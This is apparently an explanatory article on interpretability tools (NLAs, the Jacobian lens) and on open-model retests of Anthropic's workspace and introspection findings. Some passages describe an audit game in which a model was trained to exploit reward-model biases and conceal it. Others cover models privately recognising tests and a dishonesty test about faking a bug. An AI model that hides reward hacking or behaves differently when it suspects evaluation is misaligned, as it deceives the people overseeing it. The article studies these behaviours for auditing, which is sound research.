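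An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the information in the original activation.

The researchers ask the verbalizer for a description using a fixed prompt that contains a placeholder token. They replace that token's embedding with the scaled activation, and the verbalizer then generates the description as usual. The reconstructor is a shortened copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a final linear step turns its last activation into the reconstruction.

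Let $h$ be an activation, $z$ a description that the verbalizer $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ the reconstruction. Training tries to make the average error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, since each description comes with the activation that it should lead to. The verbalizer can't, because gradients don't pass through the choice of individual words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each one earns a reward of

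$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

Training then makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely. The verbalizer and reconstructor improve side by side.

This reward doesn't require readable text, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To avoid this, the researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After the training on summaries, the NLA explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60% to 80%.

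Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The style and structure of the descriptions come from Opus 4.5, and the researchers acknowledge that its summaries introduce unknown biases.

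Anthropic trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and used them when it checked Opus 4.6 for safety problems before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" came up in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language the model later switched to and almost never any other foreign language.

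This pattern led the researchers to suspect that some training data was faulty, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. An outsider with the same NLA could have suspected the same thing but couldn't have confirmed it, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data.

They also used NLAs to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The exact percentages mean little because the researchers counted a transcript if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test, so sampling more tokens would have given higher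 numbers. The comparison between conditions is more informative. When Claude rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests.

### How well NLAs work in an audit

The most demanding test in the paper is an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents, including a supposed Oxford paper describing 52 biases shared by all reward models. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because the documents claimed that reward models score recipes with chocolate higher. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use tools. It won if it discovered that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

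Auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data. Those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the common cause. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the cause outright, although its training texts didn't include the invented documents. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it presumably inherited that model's knowledge of them.

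The advantage over SAEs is clear, but auditors with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of their attempts. They also didn't find significantly more of the individual quirks. When auditors could search the original pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, an ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

The choice of layer also favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific quirks but never reward-model bias. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. However, the SAE in the comparison came from the same layer as the NLA and still didn't help.

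The biggest weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain false statements, which the paper calls *confabulations*. On a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a specific chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than names and quotations. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also true more often than ones that appeared once. False statements were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning, so longer training alone seems unlikely to eliminate them.

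Readers can check what a description says about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for what it says about the model's computation, which is usually what they want to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

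### What outsiders received with NLAs

With the paper, Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for four open models. kitft's *NLA Models* collection contains a verbalizer and a reconstructor for each of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models are much larger than those circuit-tracer first supported. Each NLA covers one layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In the auditing game, NLAs at that depth did not reveal the common cause, so an outside auditor might need to train a new one for an earlier layer.

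Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report what this takes for Gemma 3 27B. Reinforcement learning ran for 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. That is

$$16 \text{ GPUs} \times 36 \text{ hours} = 576 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

for one layer, without the preparatory training. It is less than a sixth of the estimate for a cross-layer transcoder on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, though the transcoder would cover every layer.

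Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. People without suitable hardware can use Neuronpedia, which hosts the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, give its default limit as 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour, which is enough to explore a few conversations but too little for a large experiment.

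Outside researchers soon trained NLAs too. ceselder's, described in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, explained 53% of the variance at the start of reinforcement learning and levelled off at about 78%, within the range Anthropic reports for Claude. Andy Xu trained one for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's team found that Xu's NLA worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but they couldn't use it to reproduce Anthropic's finding that a model selects a rhyme before it writes the line.

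Others found uses that the paper doesn't cover. Lin and Chanin gave the Gemma verbalizer an SAE feature direction instead of an activation, and it sometimes produced a reasonable label. They say they don't know why this works. In *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, another researcher translated feature directions from Qwen2.5 into Gemma 3's activation space, and the Gemma verbalizer's explanations still matched the features' meanings. If this holds for other pairs of models, a few good verbalizers could serve many models, and fewer groups would need to pay for their own.

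Starting any of this work from the paper alone would have been expensive, because someone would first have had to write the training code and pay for a run. Lin and Chanin also ask outsiders for a reliable benchmark that developers can't easily game. Until one exists, nobody can say how much better or worse the open NLAs are than the ones Anthropic uses on Claude.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which turns activations into words using much less compute. It refines the logit lens. Before applying the final matrix $W_U$, it estimates what the later layers would typically do to the activation.

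Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make this estimate with gradients. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final residual stream changes at that position and at all later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian contains the rate at which each number in the final vector responds to each number in the earlier one. The researchers average this matrix over positions and prompts:

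$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

On a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects how the model happens to use a concept in that context. The average keeps only the general tendency of an activation to make the model say certain words, now or later. To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the usual final steps:

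$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The researchers also asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equally strong "Rugby" component, the model answered "Rugby". The words in the lens therefore correspond to directions that affect the answer.

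Most of the paper's results are for Sonnet 4.5, with key checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and some analyses of Opus 4.6. The J-lens recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than the logit lens did on six sets of prompts where the researchers knew which concept the model had to compute. The advantage was large on some sets, such as prompts with misspelled words, and modest on others. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same content in later layers. A researcher who works mainly on those layers may gain little by switching to the J-lens.

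The J-lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black", which a reader could easily misunderstand. Its token lists are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in the middle layers some make no sense to a human reader.

### What it costs to fit a lens

Each backward pass yields the gradients of one output number. The final residual stream has as many numbers as the model is wide, so one prompt takes that many passes. The same pass reaches all the earlier layers, so fitting lenses for every layer takes no more passes than fitting one. For $P$ prompts and a model of width $d$, the number of backward passes is therefore

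$$N = P \times d.$$

Qwen3.6 27B has a width of 5,120, according to the listing in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. With 25 prompts, that makes

$$25 \times 5{,}120 = 128{,}000$$

backward passes. This sounds like a lot next to attribution patching, which takes one. But the prompts are only 128 tokens long, and software can process many passes together. A pass of this kind takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so the total is about $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations. One H100 at half its peak speed would finish in about half an hour. Actual runs will be slower, but the cost is tiny compared with the 576 GPU-hours for an NLA on a model of the same size.

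Anthropic's default of 1,000 prompts would require 5.12 million passes, or about 20 hours by the same estimate. Few people need that many, since a lens fitted on only 10 prompts did better than the older lenses on Sonnet 4.5, and more data brought modest gains. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which also retests some of the findings on an open model, describes using 10 prompts as feasible even for the largest models.

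The finished lens is also small. For Qwen3.6 27B, it has about 26 million numbers per layer, a third as many as the smallest Gemma Scope SAE for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Reading an activation with it takes one matrix multiplication before the usual final steps.

The J-lens spread faster than the other two methods because fitting it takes little compute. Anthropic released the code and its experiment prompts with the paper, and Neuronpedia put up a demonstration. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* reports that the site added ten more models within days of the launch and offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B. A volunteer collection that lists Qwen3.6 27B also has a lens for a larger model, a Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters. *jspace lenses* has lenses for five open models, including two from the Gemma 4 family that its maker fitted on 100 prompts each.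 In principle, anyone who can run a model and compute its gradients can fit a lens for it without waiting for a company to do so.

Outside researchers still can't reproduce some of the paper's experiments exactly. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted partway through a task, using ten thousand tasks from the environments in which Anthropic trains its commercial models. On a test of whether the model admits to having faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. When the researchers removed the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Outsiders could try the same method on an open model with other tasks, but if they got a different result, they couldn't tell whether the original was wrong or depended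 on Claude and Anthropic's training tasks.

### What a company can share

A company that invents a method on its own closed model can share the idea, the code, artifacts for open models, and artifacts for its own model. The value of each depends on how expensive the method is. For the J-lens, the formula and a short program are nearly enough because outsiders can make the artifacts themselves. For NLAs and cross-layer transcoders, most groups need someone else to pay for the training, so releasing only the code would mainly help other companies and a few well-funded laboratories.

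Anthropic has become quicker at sharing the first three. A usable library for circuit tracing came out nine weeks after the paper, whereas the code for NLAs and the J-lens came out with the papers. Anthropic has not released transcoders, NLAs or lenses for Claude. A company has obvious commercial reasons to withhold them, but there are also technical reasons. The verbalizer for Opus 4.6 is a further-trained copy of Opus 4.6, so publishing it would come close to publishing the model. A lens or transcoder for Claude would reveal less but would be of little use without the model. Anthropic can easily publish selected results, such as finished graphs and descriptions, but outsiders can then examine only the prompts Anthropic chose.

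OpenAI avoided this problem with the weight-sparse transformers it introduced in November 2025. Its researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, rather than training a sparse copy of a finished model. Each neuron connects to only a few others, which makes circuits easier to trace. OpenAI could publish both the code and the models because no product depends on them, so outsiders can check the findings on the same models OpenAI studied. However, these models are far weaker than the ones behind ChatGPT, and their unusual design makes it harder to generalize from them.

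| Method | Idea | Code | Artifacts for open models | Artifacts for the company's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing (Anthropic) | Paper, March 2025 | Library, May 2025 | Transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B, with cross-layer versions for the first two | Finished graphs only |
| NLAs (Anthropic) | Paper, May 2026 | Released with the paper | NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B | Selected descriptions only |
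| J-lens (Anthropic) | Paper, July 2026 | Released with the paper | Lenses for 36 models on Neuronpedia, and more from volunteers | Selected readings only |
| Weight-sparse transformers (OpenAI) | Paper, November 2025 | Released | None, since the method requires training a new model | The small research models themselves, but nothing for commercial models |

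## What retests on open models have found

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments on Claude, but they can try the same tests on open models. They have done this repeatedly for two findings. The first, made with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), is that Claude has a kind of working memory resembling conscious access in humans. The second is that Claude can sometimes notice when a researcher has altered its activations. The retests have had mixed results, and the failures are hard to interpret because every retest used a different model.

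### The workspace claims

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that specialized brain systems do most of their processing outside awareness. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can use, and people can then talk about it and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that something similar has developed in Claude. They propose that the workspace is the *J-space*, the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can account for. The J-space never made up more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

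Most of their evidence comes from swaps like the one that turned "Soccer" into "Rugby". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name an item it was thinking of, a swap put the new item among its five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also swapped unspoken steps in Claude's reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but answered "6" after they replaced "spider" with "ant". On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new step 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

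If the J-space is a shared workspace, the same swap should work for many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 types of question, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials.

They also claim that routine processing mostly bypasses the workspace. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish.

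### Two retests on Qwen3.6 27B

Anthropic sent an advance draft of its global workspace paper to Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, and asked him for a public review. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports the results of his attempt, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen3.6 27B. They fitted their lens on 25 short texts.

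Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item Qwen named. The test of *directed modulation*, in which the model has to think about something while it copies an unrelated text, was moderately successful. Tests with misspelled words and with several languages succeeded. A test of word associations gave poor scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because the test accepted only one answer and other relevant words ranked high, though a stricter reader might disagree. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model.

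The two-step questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The direction for "France" may already contain some of "Paris", in which case the swap would work even if Qwen never reasoned in two steps. Gurnee and colleagues had evidence against this explanation in Claude, where swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. Nanda suspects his team's questions were too easy to show the same pattern.

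He is still convinced that models have such a working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, though he is less sure about the details. His team also fitted a lens to a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. They used only four texts, and the fitting took about an hour on eight H200 processors. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, but they didn't check it closely. The trial shows that outsiders can fit a J-lens to a very large open model, but it doesn't show that the workspace claims hold for that model.

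Wang and Reid (2026) tested the same Qwen model more systematically in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They were mainly interested in transformers that run the same layers several times and used Qwen as an ordinary model for comparison. They rebuilt eleven types of experiment from the original study and fitted their lens on 1,000 texts.

| Test | Claude | Nanda, Blank and Bhatia, Qwen3.6 27B | Wang and Reid, Qwen3.6 27B |
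|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a swapped-in item | 88% reach the top five | Weak but positive | 69% reach the top five |
| Thinking of a concept while copying text | Works, and tends to improve with model size | Moderate success | Concept appears in 38% of trials when asked for, 7% otherwise |
| Two-step questions | 54–70% of answers change | Swapping the answer works better | 52% of answers change |
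| One swap, many types of question | 40% of answers change | Not among the reported tests | 42% of answers change |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Work in the published examples | Failed | Not among the reported tests |
| Reporting an injected concept | Works in most trials | Not among the reported tests | Failed |

Wang and Reid's 69% for naming a swapped-in item should be compared with 88% in the original work. They give the original result as 59–88%, but the 59% comes from a different intervention. Their result for many types of question is much closer to the original. They also removed the ten J-lens directions that best accounted for each activation, and Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers. It kept 97% when they removed ten random ones, so the J-lens directions clearly matter for Qwen's answers.

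The two teams used the same model but got noticeably different results for naming an item. Their lenses differ in the number and source of the texts and in the target layer, and their prompts differ too. Wang and Reid saved only the overall score for this test on Qwen, so nobody can check the individual trials for the reason.

One of Wang and Reid's apparent failures to replicate the original study may not contradict it. They looked for words from a list that Qwen had to remember and found 0.7 on average. Gurnee and colleagues reported about 25, but that figure counts the J-lens directions active at once, and they warn that several directions may stand for one idea. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, and their colleagues put the number of coherent ideas at around six in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace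 in Language Models* (2026). When Wang and Reid read the activations in a different way, their own figure rose to 2.0, and they conclude that the low count reflects the limits of the lens more than Qwen's memory.

In another test, they asked the models to think of an absent concept, and the lens never showed it. They argue that the lens can't detect content that isn't influencing the next word. That claim seems too strong, because the lens averages effects over many texts, and over later words as well as the next one. In their own copying test, the lens often showed what Qwen was thinking about while it wrote something else.

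### Chinese tokens for ambiguous sentences

The J-lens can show only single tokens, but many Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary contain a whole phrase. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia also found that on ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed tokens such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") and others for "what does it mean" and "this sentence", which the Claude study had not reported. They call these *interpretative meta-tokens* because the tokens seem to describe what the model is doing rather than what the text is about.

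They first noticed these meta-tokens at line breaks in poems. A line such as "the drummer boy marched in line" looks like prose until it ends early. Soon after the meta-tokens appeared, the lens showed "song" or "poem". The meta-tokens also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, but much less often on Wikipedia articles.

To test whether the meta-tokens affect the output, the team steered Qwen away from them. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun, but with steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. The team used six prompts, chosen because the meta-tokens were prominent there, with 50 completions each. Qwen recognized puns, rhymes and hints of wordplay less often when steered. Removing the meta-token directions, instead of steering against them, had little effect. The team calls the findings preliminary, since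 steering can also damage a model's processing.

If the effect is real, English-speaking models may have similar representations that the J-lens misses because no single English token expresses them. Blank's collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, now includes a lens for Qwen3.6 27B that scores more than 13,000 words and phrases, including "what this means". Researchers can at least use it to check whether English phrases appear in the same places as the Chinese tokens.

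### Retests on smaller models

*JLence*, a reproduction run on one Mac, covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. It counts five of six findings as reproduced, but several are based on only one or a few prompts. In the clearest example, the models had to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, while the logit lens didn't show it until layer 31.

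Swapping France for China also seemed to work at first, changing the Gemma model's answers about France to Beijing, Mandarin and Asia. But the swap also changed its answer for the capital of Germany from Berlin to Beijing, when it should have left that answer alone. The smallest Qwen model failed this check too, while the 7-billion-parameter one passed. In the two models that failed, the swap seems to have affected European countries in general, so counting only the changed answers for France would overstate the evidence.

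The sixth finding, that routine processing bypasses the workspace, did not replicate on any model tested. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed what the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model called the language, but it also made the model continue the text in French. Removing 40 J-space directions lowered its score on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for 40 random directions. This test used the same 40 J-space directions for every text, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose new ones at each token. *JLence* also chose directions separately for each text on the Qwen models, but still found no selective effect. Wang and Reid's better result on Qwen3.6 27B suggests that model size may matter, though it doesn't cover the same swap.

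A beginner in the field made a different comparison on GPT-2, checking how highly the J-lens and the logit lens each ranked the token the model was about to produce. The J-lens did better at 0 of 11 layers on GPT-2 small and at 1 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on more text didn't help. Setting the Jacobian to the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens's result, as it should if the code is correct.

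Gurnee and colleagues, though, value the J-lens for showing concepts that the model doesn't say, not for predicting the next token. On Claude, too, it rarely shows the next token before the last few layers. The beginner also compared how well the lenses predicted the five tokens after the next one, and the J-lens did worse again. This test is closer to the original claim, but it still covers only words that appear in the text. The results are a good reason not to use the J-lens to predict GPT-2's output, but they are weak evidence against a workspace, especially because GPT-2 can do very little silent reasoning.

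### Can models notice an injected concept?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised the introspection test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added a vector representing a concept, such as text in all capitals, to the residual stream while Claude processed a conversation. He had told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts" this way, and he asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. In other trials he injected nothing.

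A model doesn't pass just by talking about capital letters, because steering often makes a model mention a concept. Lindsey looked for cases in which Claude reported an injection before it had written anything that could give the concept away. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections about 20% of the time, with the best results about two thirds of the way through the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains that detection is persuasive because a vector for capital letters has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so it shouldn't by itself make a model report one.

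*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* sets out three possible readings of Lindsey's result. Introspection could be common in large post-trained models, depend on how Anthropic trains its models, or occur only in the most advanced Claude models. To try to refute the first reading, an independent researcher injected two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", into Llama at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt. None of the 400 injection trials met Lindsey's criteria. Llama produced no false positives in the 80 trials without an injection.

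At low strengths, Llama wrote sensible text but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. A finer search between the two found no strength at which it named the concept in sensible text, and trials at other layers didn't find one either.

The 400 trials make the result look more certain than it is, because Claude reached 20% only at the best layer and strength. Llama had 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. If its true success rate at one of these settings had been 20%, the chance of seeing no successes there would have been

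$$(1-0.20)^{20} \approx 0.012,$$

or about 1%. With a true rate of 5%, the chance would have been about 36%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Llama doesn't match Claude at these settings, but it could easily have missed a weaker ability. Two concepts are also very few. To fit the model on eight processors, the researcher had to store its weights at reduced precision, which may have affected the result.

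Other open models have done better on parts of the test. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a retest by Lederman and Mahowald, whose models could often tell that something was wrong but made up an answer about which concept had been injected. Detecting an injection and identifying its content therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms. A model that can only detect injections would fail Lindsey's test, which also requires it to identify the concept.

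Lederman and Mahowald also examined a less impressive explanation for the detection. Steering changes what text a model predicts, so the actual conversation may be improbable under those predictions. The model could then report an anomaly without any access to its own activations.

In *Latent Introspection*, vgel and colleagues looked for a weaker signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, and they measured the probabilities of its possible answers, not just the answer it gave. They found signs of detection in this model and two larger ones. In the Qwen model, the signal was strongest a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply, so the model may detect an injection without reporting it. Results from Macar and colleagues also suggest this. They found features that block such reports, and suppressing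 those features increased detection.

Steering sometimes makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, and this alone can cause a small rise in the probability of "yes". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reduces this problem with a prompt that tells the model half the trials contain an injection and asks it to begin its answer with 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection. Because the model answers with a number, a general tendency to say "yes" no longer counts as detection.

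The workspace study contains a related test, in which Claude reported an injected J-lens direction in most trials. Wang and Reid found no such effect in Qwen3.6 27B, where the best injected concept reached only rank 173 among possible answers. But Ouro, with only 2.6 billion parameters, gave the injected concept as its most likely answer 31% of the time, so a model evidently doesn't have to be large to pass this version of the test. Ouro runs its layers four times, and its developers trained it to produce a usable answer after each pass. Wang and Reid think this training explains the difference, but that is only a plausible guess because the two models differ in many other ways.

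### What a failed retest can mean

A retest can fail because the original claim is wrong, the open model is too weak, its training differs in a way that matters, or the retest contains errors. Outsiders can check the retest for errors and test whether the model is too weak, but they can only partly test the effect of training. They also can't establish whether a claim about Claude is true.

Errors are the easiest to look for. The teams that tested Qwen3.6 27B could run each other's prompts with each other's lenses, which would show whether the lens or the prompts caused the different results. They should also vary the strength of each swap. Neuronpedia found that it is easy to make swaps too strong on smaller models, which also need swaps at fewer layers. Doubling the strength raised the number of successful swaps on Claude from 76 to 101 of 192, but lowered it on Ouro from 73 to 14. Someone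 who copied a setting from the Claude study without checking it could get a failure unrelated to the claim.

To find out whether a model is too weak, researchers can check that it solves the task without any intervention. Wang and Reid did this for Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that they also tested. The lens showed that Huginn had recognized the language of a passage, but the model couldn't name the passage's author in any of eight attempts. Researchers would therefore learn nothing about a workspace from a failed swap on that question. For poetry and arithmetic, a good next step would be to test several sizes of Qwen on problems that each of them can solve. If the swaps worked in the larger models, weakness would be the likely reason for the earlier failure. If they also failed in a much stronger open model, that explanation would be much less plausible.

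The effect of training is harder to isolate. The Llama researcher tentatively attributes Claude's introspection to Anthropic's post-training, and Lindsey's results make this plausible, since versions of Claude without post-training didn't pass the test. Outsiders could run the test on a fully open model after each training stage. If the ability appeared after one of them, that would show that this kind of training can produce it. But learning which part of Anthropic's training produced it in Claude would require comparing versions of Claude that differ only in that part, and only Anthropic can make them.

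A claim can also be wrong because something else explains the original result, and a well-designed test can sometimes show which explanation is right. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model well suited to studying the two-step questions. One module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is, so the model can answer "Where is the football?" only if information passes between them.

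Suppose that in one story Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football in the kitchen. He and Wu take the first module's message from the second story and insert it while the model processes the first story. If the second module doesn't use the message, the model still answers "room". If the message already contains the finished answer, the model answers "kitchen". If the message only names Bill and the second module looks up where Bill is in the first story, the model answers "hospital". The model gave this third kind of answer in 97% of cases.

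An outside researcher could adapt this test to Qwen's J-space by asking two-step questions about facts invented in the prompt. The direction for a name like "Bill" can't already contain a location made up for that prompt, so the test would avoid the problem with France and Paris. A positive result would strengthen the workspace claim for Qwen, while a negative one would suggest that the earlier swaps worked because the swapped directions already contained the answer. Anthropic would still have to run the same test to settle the question for Claude.

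Retests on open models also can't, on their own, refute Lindsey's claim that Claude noticed a change in its own activations. If models report an injection only because the conversation looks unusual, they should do so less often when the conversation is already about the injected concept. Researchers can test this on open models now. If detection disappeared there, Lindsey's result could still be right, because Claude may detect injections in a different way. He would have to give up the claim if detection disappeared in the same test on Claude.

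## Whether findings on open models hold for closed ones

The retests checked whether findings about Claude also held in open models. Outside researchers more often need to do the reverse and use an open model to draw conclusions about a closed one they can't study. An open model used this way is called a *surrogate model*, and how far researchers can trust it depends on what they want to claim about the closed model. Two models that give the same answers may rely on different parts of the prompt, or may rely on the same parts but process them differently.

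### Measuring agreement through an interface

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares how far eleven models agree on answers and on the reasons for them. To get a measurement that also works on closed models, the team used questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "true" and "false", and the token probabilities that some companies' interfaces return.

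Let $z$ be a model's final activation after rescaling, and let $u_{\text{true}}$ and $u_{\text{false}}$ be the columns of $W_U$ for the two answers. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary. An outsider who sees only a few probabilities can't work out this constant, but subtracting one log-probability from the other removes it:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z\cdot(u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}).$$

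This difference, the *log-odds*, measures how strongly the final activation favours "true" over "false". A value of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

To find out what an answer depends on, Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. The *leave-one-out attribution* of sentence $i$ is the resulting drop in the log-odds:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i).$$

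They then calculated two scores for each surrogate $S$ and target $T$:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S,\, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\, \Delta\ell_T).$$

Here $r^2$ is the share of the variation in the target's values that a straight line can predict from the surrogate's values. $F_{\text{pred}}$ measures how closely the two models' answers match, and $F_{\text{attr}}$ measures how closely the sentences those answers depend on match.

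Findings on open and closed models can differ. In an invented example, two models read three sentences about a bridge and judge whether the statement "People can cycle across the bridge" is true.

| Passage (invented) | Log-odds of "true", model A | Log-odds of "true", model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Without "The bridge has a cycle lane." | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Without "Thousands of cyclists cross it every day." | 2.8 | 0.4 |
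| Without "It opened in 1932." | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Both models answer "true" with the same confidence. But the sentence about the cycle lane has an attribution of 2.5 in model A and 0.1 in model B, while the sentence about daily cyclists has 0.2 in model A and 2.6 in model B. Someone who used model A as a surrogate for model B would predict model B's answer correctly but mistakenly attribute it to the sentence about the cycle lane.

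### What the eleven models showed

The main results come from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. Across the 55 pairs of models, the median agreement was 0.72 on answers and 0.45 on attributions. The medians were slightly lower, at 0.67 and 0.40, for pairs in which the team ran one model itself and could reach the other only through an interface.

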